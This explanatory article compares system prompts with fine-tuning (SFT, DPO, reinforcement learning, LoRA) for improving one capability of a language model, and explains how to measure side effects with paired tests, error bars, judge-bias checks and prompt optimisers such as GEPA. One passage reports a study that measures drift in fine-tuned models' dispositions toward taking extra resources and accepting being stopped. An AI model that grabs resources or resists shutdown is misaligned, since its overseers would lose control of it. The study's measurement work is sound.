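# System prompts and fine-tuning as ways to raise one capability of a language model, and their side effects on others

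## What is the difference between a system prompt and fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of numbers called weights determine which token is likely to come next, and the company that builds the model sets them in training. Most organisations that use a model did not build it. For example, a shop that wants a support assistant might rent a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download one whose weights are public (an open-weight model). If the model does some things badly, the shop has two common remedies. It can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, or it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material the shop chooses.

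People usually use a system prompt or fine-tuning to improve one ability, called the target capability, but either method can also change others. For example, a system prompt that improves an assistant's arithmetic might make its apologies longer, and fine-tuning it on arithmetic might make its French worse. Any such change outside the target capability, good or bad, is called a side effect.

### Changing the condition and changing the weights

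A language model with weights θ assigns a reply y to a customer's message x the probability p_θ(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each conditioned on the message and the reply tokens before it. A system prompt s adds text to the condition, which changes the probability to p_θ(y|s,x) without changing the weights. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′, so the probability becomes p_θ′(y|x). A deployer can do both at once.

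Suppose a customer returns three lamps that cost $18.40 each before a 15% discount, and asks a shop's model how much she will get back. The answer is 3 × 18.40 × 0.85, or $46.92. In this example, which uses invented percentages, the model gets only 60% of such questions right, mostly because it tends to state a total without working it out. The shop can add a line to the system prompt, "Write out each step of a calculation before giving the total", which raises accuracy to 80% but lets it fall back to 60% if the shop deletes the line. Or the shop can train the model on 500 worked refunds, which raises accuracy to 85% whatever the system prompt contains, or with no prompt at all.

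A second customer asks whether the shop opens on Sundays. The question involves no arithmetic, but the reply still comes from p_θ(y|s,x) with the system prompt, or from p_θ′(y|x) after fine-tuning, because neither method is limited to refund questions.

A system prompt and fine-tuning differ partly in how they act inside the model. For every token it processes, a model computes and stores two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. Each later token draws on a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that depend partly on the keys. According to *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026), a prompt works by adding its own keys and values to this store, but it can add only those that the model's frozen parameters compute from text. The averaging weights add up to one, so the more weight a token gives to the prompt, the less it can give to the conversation. Fine-tuning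 can change how the model computes keys and values from text.

The boundary between a system prompt and fine-tuning is less sharp than the notation suggests. Gupta and colleagues tried a method in between, called prefix tuning. They left the model's weights unchanged and directly trained the stored keys and values that the model would normally compute from the words of a prompt. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, this reached 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and beat conventional fine-tuning on the same examples. Prompts made of worked examples brought only modest gains. So a model with frozen weights can do more than ordinary text prompts get it to do, at least at that size.

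A model processes a system prompt the same way it processes any other text. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) explains that system prompts have special standing because models are trained to give some instructions priority over others. The provider's rules rank highest, followed by the deployer's system prompt and then the user's messages. This priority is only a tendency, so a system prompt changes the probabilities of a model's responses, sometimes greatly, but doesn't guarantee any particular response. The paper reviews 287 papers on such instructions and finds contradictory claims about what they achieve, including several findings that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values that a prompt's author defines.

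### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. Somebody supplies a good answer y for each question x, and the training program adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more probable, given what comes before it. The quantity it lowers is the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the answer's t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. If the model gives the token "46" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The program works out which small change in each weight would lower the total, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples. Since every token counts, the model picks up the examples' length, tone and layout together with their arithmetic. The answers also tend to come from people or from another model, which makes this off-policy training: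 it pushes the model towards text that it might seldom have produced itself. In Google Cloud's tuning service, SFT leaves out the intermediate reasoning that newer models write before they answer, and the company recommends reinforcement learning to customers who want to tune such models without degrading that reasoning.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each answer, let Δ be the change in its log-probability since training began, that is, log p_θ(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x), where p_ref is the model before training. DPO lowers

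L(θ) = − log σ( β (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected) ),

in which σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The constant β governs drift: the larger it is, the smaller the departure from the starting model that suffices to bring the loss down. Only the gap between the two answers enters the formula. Training can therefore succeed while the preferred answer itself becomes less probable, so long as the rejected one falls further, and the probability that both lose has to go to some other text that nobody has examined.

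Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a way to score the model's answers, but no example answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a loop in which the model generates answers to a set of prompts, a reward function r scores them, and the service changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In symbols, training raises the average of r(x,y) over replies y that the model samples from p_θ(y|x). This is called on-policy training because the model learns from text it has just produced. The score can come from a comparison with a known answer, another model acting as judge, or a program the customer writes. For refunds, a few lines of code could compare the total in the reply with the true one, but they would give full marks to a rude reply with the right total.

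SFT, DPO and RL differ in their training signal. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which numbers are trained, and it can be combined with any of the three. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with an inner dimension (the "rank") of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Deployers call this add-on an adapter. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, an adapter costs less to train than the full set of weights and needs less data, but full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. The adapter's small size limits the kind of change it can make, but BA still acts on every token that passes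 through the layer, whatever the topic.

### How the two routes compare in use

A system prompt is easier to undo than fine-tuning. Deleting the prompt restores p_θ(y|x) exactly, starting with the next conversation. Detaching a LoRA adapter also restores the original model, provided the deployer has not permanently merged the adapter into W. After full fine-tuning, the deployer can reliably restore the original model only from a saved copy of the old weights.

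Being able to remove a system prompt or detach an adapter doesn't protect customers while it is in use. If the assistant's French is worse in that state, it is worse for everyone who writes in French. Reversibility makes the damage easy to end once somebody has noticed it. The same is true of forgetting, the loss through fine-tuning of an ability that the model had before, but detaching the adapter to restore that ability also removes the gain.

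A deployer can limit the side effects by applying the system prompt or the fine-tuned adapter only to requests that need it, such as those that mention a refund. This requires a way to sort the requests, and some don't fit a single category. For example, a reply to an angry customer who got the wrong refund needs both arithmetic and tact.

Fine-tuning needs much more data than a system prompt. Writing a system prompt takes no data, although its author needs a set of test questions to tell whether it worked. Programs called prompt optimisers use such questions to search for better wording automatically. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for SFT. According to Google Cloud, RL typically needs dozens to a few hundred prompts, each with any reference material the scoring requires. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues,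 both LoRA and full SFT tended to overfit when data was scarce, fitting the training examples at the expense of new questions. Google Cloud advises its customers to find the best prompt first, then fine-tune if errors persist.

Either a system prompt or fine-tuning can be cheaper per request. The model has to process the system prompt along with every message, and the work of processing a prompt grows roughly with the square of its length, so long instructions and worked examples are expensive. Providers reduce this cost by storing the result of processing a shared opening and reusing it. Fine-tuning can make the instructions unnecessary, but providers may charge more for hosted tuned models. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price for requests to tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. Let a be the cost, at base prices, of the customer's message and the reply, and b the cost of the instructions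 that training would replace. The prompted model costs a + b per request and the tuned one 1.5a, so tuning saves money only if b is more than half of a. This comparison leaves out the cost of training and any discount for stored prompts, both of which favour the system prompt.

### Who can fine-tune a current model

Anyone who deploys a model can write a system prompt for it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a provider that offers it as a service, and by December 2026 few of the leading closed models could still be fine-tuned this way.

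OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Since May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on it have been unable to start, and in July the company also shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create new training jobs on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions. An organisation that relies on one of these can try its old system prompt on the successor model, but it can't transfer the tuned weights.

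Anthropic's Claude API does not offer fine-tuning, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, though customers may ask their contact at the company about it. In 2024, according to *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic let customers fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, on Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* in June 2026. However, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that AWS had stopped taking new training jobs for Haiku in March, when it classed the model as "Legacy", and that it retired the model on 10 September in the one region where customers could tune it.

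Google offers the most fine-tuning options of the three. SFT became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two lighter models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can also apply RL to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The notes up to 23 November list no tuning option for the newer Gemini 4 models, which Google released between mid-October and mid-November.

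Anyone with suitable hardware can train open-weight models however they like, and those without it can use hosted services. In February, AWS extended reinforcement learning on Bedrock to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and the Qwen family, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). So an ordinary customer who wants the strongest closed model must mostly rely on the system prompt, while one who wants to fine-tune will mostly choose among smaller hosted models and open-weight ones.

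### Capabilities and default behaviours

A score can change because the model's capability changed or because its default behaviour did, and the support assistant is an example of both. A capability is what a model can do on some class of tasks when the conditions give it a fair chance. It can be defined more exactly as the highest average score the model reaches on those tasks under any reasonable prompt. A default behaviour is what the model does when nobody has specified otherwise, such as how long its replies are, whether it uses bullet points, and how readily it apologises. Verbosity is the standard example of a default, since a model asked for two sentences generally writes two. Getting a total right depends on capability, so asking for a correct total does not by itself produce one.

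By this definition, the shop's added line about writing out each step did not teach the model anything. The model could already reach 80% on refunds, but it scored lower because it usually answered straight away. The 85% after training is harder to interpret, because training may have improved the model's arithmetic or may only have made it work step by step by default. To find out, the shop would have to compare that score with the original model's score under the best prompt it could devise. Since nobody can try every prompt, any measured capability is a lower bound on what the model can do.

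According to Gupta and colleagues, many practitioners use prompts mainly to steer behaviour and turn to training for new reasoning skills. However, the same paper cites many studies in which worked examples in the prompt match or beat fine-tuning when data is limited.

A loss after fine-tuning can be a changed default or a damaged capability. Suppose that after training on terse refund answers, the assistant explains the shop's guarantee in a single line. If it still gives a full and accurate explanation when a customer asks for one, its default has changed, and a sentence in the system prompt may fix that. If the fuller explanation is now wrong where it used to be right, the training has damaged a capability, and fixing it probably means training again. A changed default isn't forgetting, but it is still a side effect, because customers who don't think to ask for more get only the single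 line.

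## How can a side effect on another capability be measured?

A deployer can measure side effects by giving the model the same tests before and after a change and comparing the scores. Scores also differ because of chance and faults in the scoring, so the deployer has to check carefully whether the change caused a difference.

### Testing before and after

The shop first chooses a target test, such as 200 refund questions with known answers, and several tests of abilities it wants to keep. These might include French, explaining the guarantee, and refusing to give out another customer's address. It scores the unchanged model on every test, adds the system prompt or fine-tunes the model, and then repeats every test, including the French one, with the new prompt or weights in place.

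Let A₀ and A₁ be the target scores before and after the change, and let B₀ⱼ and B₁ⱼ be the scores on the j-th of m other tests. The gain G and the retention change R are

G = A₁ − A₀

R = (1/m) Σⱼ (B₁ⱼ − B₀ⱼ).

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) uses these definitions to compare fine-tuning methods. If refund accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, and the scores on three other tests change by −6, 0 and +3 points, then G is 25 points and R is −1 point.

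The "before" model should be the one the shop would otherwise use, including any existing system prompt. All other settings should stay the same, and if a setting will vary in use, the shop needs results for each value. For example, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a small model that can reason in writing before it answers and fine-tuned versions of it on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. Kaplan then asked them about topics such as taking extra resources and accepting being stopped. With reasoning on, even a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same models gave worse answers as the harmful share rose.

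R also depends on which tests go into it. Joshi and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes a free-form answer, but only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A deployer who used only multiple-choice tests would have missed most of the damage.

### Choosing between versions

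A deployer usually has several versions to choose from, such as different wordings of a prompt or training runs with different settings. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model three times and gets these (invented) results, in points:

| Training run | Gain G | Retention change R | G + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 18 | −1 | 17 |
| Moderate | 24 | −3 | 21 |
| Aggressive | 26 | −9 | 17 |

If the shop looks only at refunds, it will pick the aggressive run, which gains 2 more points than the moderate one but loses 6 more points of retention. Joshi and colleagues propose two rules that account for both gain and retention. Under the sum rule, the shop picks the version with the highest G + R, which is the moderate run. Under the budget rule, it picks the version with the highest G among those whose average loss, −R, is no more than a fixed budget ε. With a budget of 2 points, that is the gentle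 run.

The sum rule makes one point on the target worth one point on the average of the other tests. With nine other tests, a fall of 18 points on one of them lowers R by only 2 points, so a 3-point gain on the target would outweigh it. The budget rule has the same weakness because it also relies on the average. If the shop must keep a particular ability, such as refusing to give out addresses, it should set a separate limit for the test of that ability.

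Running a large set of tests on every version takes a lot of computing, but a few tests may be enough to choose between versions. Joshi and colleagues looked for groups of three tests that led to the same choices as their full set of nine. Using a chemistry task, they picked one test each of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. These three tests led to the same choices as all nine on two further tasks. A small set can't show which of the other abilities have changed, so the full set still needs to be run on the chosen version.

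### What an average hides

A side effect can affect a model's capabilities, its default behaviours, or how reliably it carries out instructions. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) groups its tests this way, and each group needs a different kind of test. To test a capability, the shop should use its best prompt and check whether the answers are right. To test a default, it should ask a plain question and record the reply's length, layout and tone, and whether the model refuses. To test reliability, it can ask for something a program can check, such as a reply of at most 50 words, and count how often the model complies.

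If these results are averaged into a single score, gains and losses can cancel out. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on chemistry questions, its average on the nine other tests fell by only 1.4 points, from 61.9% to 60.5%. But its score for writing code rose by 5.8 points, and its score for following instructions fell by 9.0. In a preliminary run covering seven aspects of a model's conduct, Kaplan similarly found that two shifted clearly while the overall score didn't move.

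Gains and losses can also cancel out within one test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, separately count the items that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. If 8% of items go each way, the score stays the same, but the model now fails on items it used to get right, and its gains elsewhere don't help a customer who asks about one of those.

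Some of these flips result only from guessing. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, and so scores about 70%. If it guesses again on a second run, 0.40 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 7.5%, of the items will go from right to wrong, and as many will go from wrong to right, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips, calculated from the overall scores and the number of options. In this example, their formula would subtract only 3 percentage points. It treats guessing before and after training as unrelated, whereas a model whose knowledge hasn't changed guesses on the same questions both times.

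### Telling a side effect from chance

Suppose the shop has 100 questions in French, and after the change about 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong. For each question, let d be +1 if the answer became right, −1 if it became wrong, and 0 if nothing changed. The change in the score is the average of d. If flips go both ways about equally often, d has a variance of about 0.10, and the standard error of the change (the typical size of its error due to chance) is

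√(0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in French runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 3, so the measured 3-point fall could be due to chance.

A sample-size formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions the shop would need. For a real effect of 3 points, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870.

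The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the test's power). Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many questions, or about 3,500, because the effect is squared in the formula. In Miller's example, which uses slightly different assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

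These figures depend on pairing, which means using the same questions before and after. If the shop used 100 new questions the second time, and the model got about 80% right, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points, because one set might happen to be harder.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that in paired comparisons this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers can establish only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing and averaging lower that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting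 for how randomly it picks tokens, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the scores vary more from question to question.

Related questions give a less precise result than the same number of independent ones. The 2,500 items in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error nearly doubled. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. If the shop gets 100 French questions by rephrasing each of 20 questions five times, its result will be less precise than one from 100 independent questions.

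The results of fine-tuning also vary from run to run, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. In one experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the gain had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across three runs of the same recipe. The French test can show that one set of weights has lost some French, but it takes several runs to show that the recipe tends to cause the loss.

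The shop can check its whole procedure with what Kaplan calls a null test, scoring the unchanged model twice and comparing the results as if something had changed. The difference should be close to zero, and the number of flips shows how much movement to expect from chance alone. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on data with different shares of harmful advice to test whether his method could detect changes of known strength. He cites Messing's finding that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

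A test can miss a real side effect. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, a measured change of zero on 100 questions is still compatible with a loss of about 6 percentage points. On 870 questions, the largest compatible loss is about 2 points. Kaplan recommends stating this limit whenever a test finds no change.

### False alarms among many tests

The more abilities the shop tests, the more likely it is to find a side effect that isn't there. Suppose that it tests 20 abilities independently, that the change affected none of them, and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

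1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each has only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm is then just under 5%, but detecting a real 3-point loss with 80% power takes about 1,660 questions per ability instead of 870. Alternatively, the shop can use new questions to retest any ability that seemed to change in the first round. An unaffected ability has only a 5% chance of producing a second false alarm.

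Corrections of this kind often change the conclusions. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared ways of making AI judges fairer. Five of 20 comparisons were statistically significant before correction, and three were after. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

### Tuning and testing on the same items

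If the shop tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be too high. Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good and 10% of answers change between right and wrong from any one prompt to another. The winner will still score about 4 points above the average by luck. Retention will also look too high if the shop picks the version that seems to lose the least. The shop should therefore choose with one set of questions and report results from another.

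Joshi and colleagues did this for all their tests except one of software tool use, which had only 97 items, so they used all 97 both to choose and to report. They say that reusing items didn't change their qualitative conclusions, which is plausible because many of the differences they studied were far larger than 4 points. Reusing items is more likely to mislead a deployer who is looking for a 3-point side effect.

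Training examples can also overlap with test questions, in which case a high score on those questions partly reflects memorization. Joshi and colleagues removed 44 exact duplicates from a set of 1,194 bar exam questions, but many of the remaining questions were rewordings of training examples.

### Judges that favour length or layout

There is no single correct way to explain a guarantee or calm an angry customer, so deployers often have another AI model judge the replies. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is true for a judge that is equally strict with every reply. But if a judge favours long replies and the new system prompt makes replies longer, the bias doesn't cancel even though it stays the same, and the assistant's explanations will seem to have improved.

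Studies disagree on how much judges favour length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one about 2.8 times as long as the other. Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini 2.5 models chose the longer answer more often, by 24 to 44 percentage points. GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer.

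All five of these judges were also among the 21, so the disagreement probably comes from the test pairs. Norman and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed in quality as well as length, which can mask a preference for length. Soumik's pairs isolate that preference and are closer to what happens when an assistant starts saying the same things at greater length.

Layout had a larger effect. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, while two human readers preferred them only slightly. If fine-tuning makes the assistant stop using bullet points, such a judge may rate its explanations as worse.

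When a question has a correct answer, scoring by a fixed rule is safer than using an AI judge. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, scored the same answers with an AI judge and with a program that compared the chosen option with the correct one. On general knowledge questions, their largest model picked the right option 82% of the time, but the judge gave it full marks only 58% of the time. On medical questions, the judge's figure was too high, at 89% compared with the program's 83%.

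### Cut-off answers and format failures

Testers usually limit the number of tokens in a response. If the model reaches the limit before it gives its answer, it scores zero, even if it was on the way to the right one. Garg and Sagtani set a limit of 256 tokens for general knowledge questions, which cut off 65% of responses, and 512 for medical questions, which cut off 57%. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of cut-off responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. Almost all the responses in which the scoring program found no answer at the lower limit had been cut off.

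A token limit most harms the version that writes more. *LatentMD* (2026) reports that under the same 7,168-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 12 to 13% of its answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost none. Gemini's answers were two to three times as long, and it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. The shop's instruction to write out each step could cause a similar apparent loss on tests that have nothing to do with refunds. Leaving out the cut-off answers doesn't solve the problem, because the two versions would then be scored on different questions. Garg and Sagtani recommend a limit high enough to cut off fewer than 5% of answers. If the shop's own service has a strict limit, though, the loss is a real side effect, because customers will get cut-off answers too.

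An answer can also be correct but in a form that the scoring program can't read. Harmon and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned to write code put their answers to ordinary questions inside a program. Others gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. As a result, how much the models appeared to have forgotten depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the answers. Harmless differences in formatting affected the standard scoring of one coding test, so Joshi and colleagues ran the model's code instead.

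A format failure is still a side effect if the test asked for a particular format, but it reflects how reliably the model follows instructions, without showing that the model has lost knowledge. The shop can separate the two by scoring each answer twice, once by a strict rule that requires the right format and once by a lenient rule that accepts a correct answer in any form. If only the strict score falls, the model is still giving correct answers, but software that reads its replies may stop working.

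## How far can a system prompt raise a capability?

Because a capability is defined as the score a model reaches with the best reasonable prompt, a system prompt can only bring the model's score closer to that limit. How much a deployer gains depends on how far the existing prompt falls short and whether anyone can find a better one. People usually try a few wordings by hand, while prompt optimisers can test thousands.

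### Searching for a general system prompt

Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026), in *SPRIG*, looked for a single system prompt that would help with many kinds of task. They started with 300 prompts from earlier research and used GPT-4o to expand them into 9,000 short components, such as "Let's think step by step". The components fell into nine categories, including step-by-step reasoning, roles, emotional appeals and safety rules. Their program, SPRIG, then ran a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates.

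Testing every candidate on every task would have taken too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of two prompts would score higher. In each of 25 rounds, SPRIG discards the half of the prompts that this model ranks lowest. It makes new prompts from the best tenth by adding, deleting, rephrasing, merging or reordering components, or mixing the components of two prompts. Then it tests 100 prompts on 42 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and uses the scores to improve the small model.

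On three small open-weight models from 2024, the winning prompts improved the average score by about 10% compared with no system prompt. ProTeGi, an optimiser that writes separate instructions for each task, did slightly better, and combining it with the winning prompts did better still. The gains were largest in reasoning and mathematics and smallest on knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these mostly test what a model stored during training, which general instructions can't add to.

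Five multilingual benchmarks that were not used in the search brought the total to 47 kinds of task. The English system prompts significantly improved scores on four of the five. However, the same prompts did not significantly improve the scores of much larger models from the same families, perhaps because those models already behaved as instructed without the prompts.

Gains on new tasks can also be smaller than the main reported gain. Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, reran SPRIG and tested the resulting prompt on 14 tasks it had not been optimised for. The average score rose from 32.2 with a default prompt to 35.0. Their own optimiser, MetaSPO, reached 41.4. It rewrites the system prompt in response to wrong answers from many tasks and also improves the accompanying task instructions. Nearly two-thirds of MetaSPO's gain came from three product-review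 analysis tasks, and scores on two question-answering tasks fell.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

SPRIG uses only the scores to decide which changes to keep. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that also uses the text of the model's attempts, including its reasoning and any error messages. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works as follows:

1. It scores the starting prompt on a validation set, a group of questions that it uses to compare prompts.
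2. It picks a prompt, runs it on three training questions, and records each attempt in full, with the score and any written feedback.
3. It gives this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures in words and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same three questions. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool of candidates.
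5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its budget of attempts, and then returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Suppose the shop's model answers the question about the three lamps with $55.20, and the feedback gives the correct refund as $46.92. A score of zero shows only that the answer was wrong. The diagnosing model can use the full record to identify the omitted discount and add a line about discounts to the prompt.

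When choosing which prompt to rewrite next, GEPA also considers prompts that don't have the highest average score. It keeps any prompt that has the best score on at least one validation question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on some. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, favouring those with the best score on more questions. For example, one prompt might get most refunds right, while another has a lower average but is the only one that works for refunds in foreign currencies. GEPA would keep the second prompt, whereas an optimiser that always built on the highest average would abandon it. When Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks, it raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 points when GEPA always rewrote the best prompt so far.

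### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times (12 in most of these runs) and compares each attempt's score r_i with the average for that group. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where sd is the standard deviation. Training favours attempts with a positive advantage. If all 12 attempts fail, they all have the same score, and the model learns nothing from that question.

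The comparison used one model, Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2025. These are the scores on questions that neither method had used:

| Task | What it tests | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 |
| HoVer | Finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 |
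| PUPA | Using an outside model without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.8 | +5.9 |

GEPA did about 6 points better than GRPO on average and up to 19 points better on a single task. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. LiveBench-Math had about 123 test questions, and GEPA's lead on it amounts to less than one question. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, which each model attempted five times, so GRPO's 6-point lead amounts to about two problems. The large gaps are all in tasks where the model has to search for documents.

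GEPA also needed fewer attempts than GRPO. The figure of "up to 35 times fewer" comes from the most favourable case, IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and GRPO used 24,000. But confirming that this prompt was the best required trying others, and GEPA's full budget on IFBench was about 3,600 attempts. Its full budgets averaged 3,936 attempts across the six tasks, about a sixth of GRPO's.

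### Did GRPO get a fair run?

GRPO's set-up was reasonable in several ways. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and two other settings by hand and used a validation set to decide when to stop training. In the main comparison they trained a LoRA adapter, which could have held GRPO back, but the gap was similar when they fully fine-tuned the model on a simpler version of HoVer.

The training may still have been too short. At 12 attempts per question, the budget of 24,000 attempts covers only 2,000 questions, or about 13 passes through HotpotQA's 150 training examples. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. They also say that the program accumulated changes for 20 steps before each update to the weights. If these are the same steps as the 500 that make up the run, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times. That would help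 explain why the score on HotpotQA rose by just one point.

The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the documents that the model had failed to find, whereas GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that such comparisons mix up what a method can express, how efficiently it searches, and how much information its feedback contains. GEPA's lead could come entirely from the last two. The paper also mentions a comparison by Chang and Chen in which GRPO did better than a prompt optimiser on some tasks.

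The starting prompts probably favoured GEPA as well. In the HotpotQA system, the model searches once, summarises the results, and then writes a second search query. The original prompt for that second query only told the model to write one from the question and the summary. GEPA's version explains that the query should find documents the first search missed, and gives examples. GRPO changes only the weights, so its model kept the original prompt and could learn the purpose of the second search only from scores. A deployer would normally write a clearer prompt before training, and the comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would have done with one.

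The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a prompt optimiser can beat a short run of reinforcement learning when the original prompt is vague and the feedback is detailed. It doesn't show that a prompt can improve a model's performance more than training can.

GEPA had no such competitor on the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, where it raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it had optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, but SPRIG's prompts stopped helping on larger models. This may be because GEPA's prompts describe the task, which even a strong model needs to be told, while SPRIG's contain general advice, such as breaking a problem into parts.

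### Later tests of prompt optimisers

GEPA's results have varied widely since then. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested it with a DeepSeek reasoning model on MATH-500. Accuracy rose significantly, from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a hand-written prompt added 2 points, which was not a significant gain. GEPA's improvement came largely from fixing format failures, so it doesn't mean the model became better at mathematics. Its prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the style of the answer key. The prompt also shortened the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727, which made the model faster.

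Other researchers saw little or no gain. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B approve of a user's actions only when a human adviser had done so. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had not found a prompt that beat the original. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts left performance close to that of the unmodified model on varied sets of reasoning questions. Optimising on a small selection of the questions worked better, but optimising on only one produced a prompt that failed on new questions.

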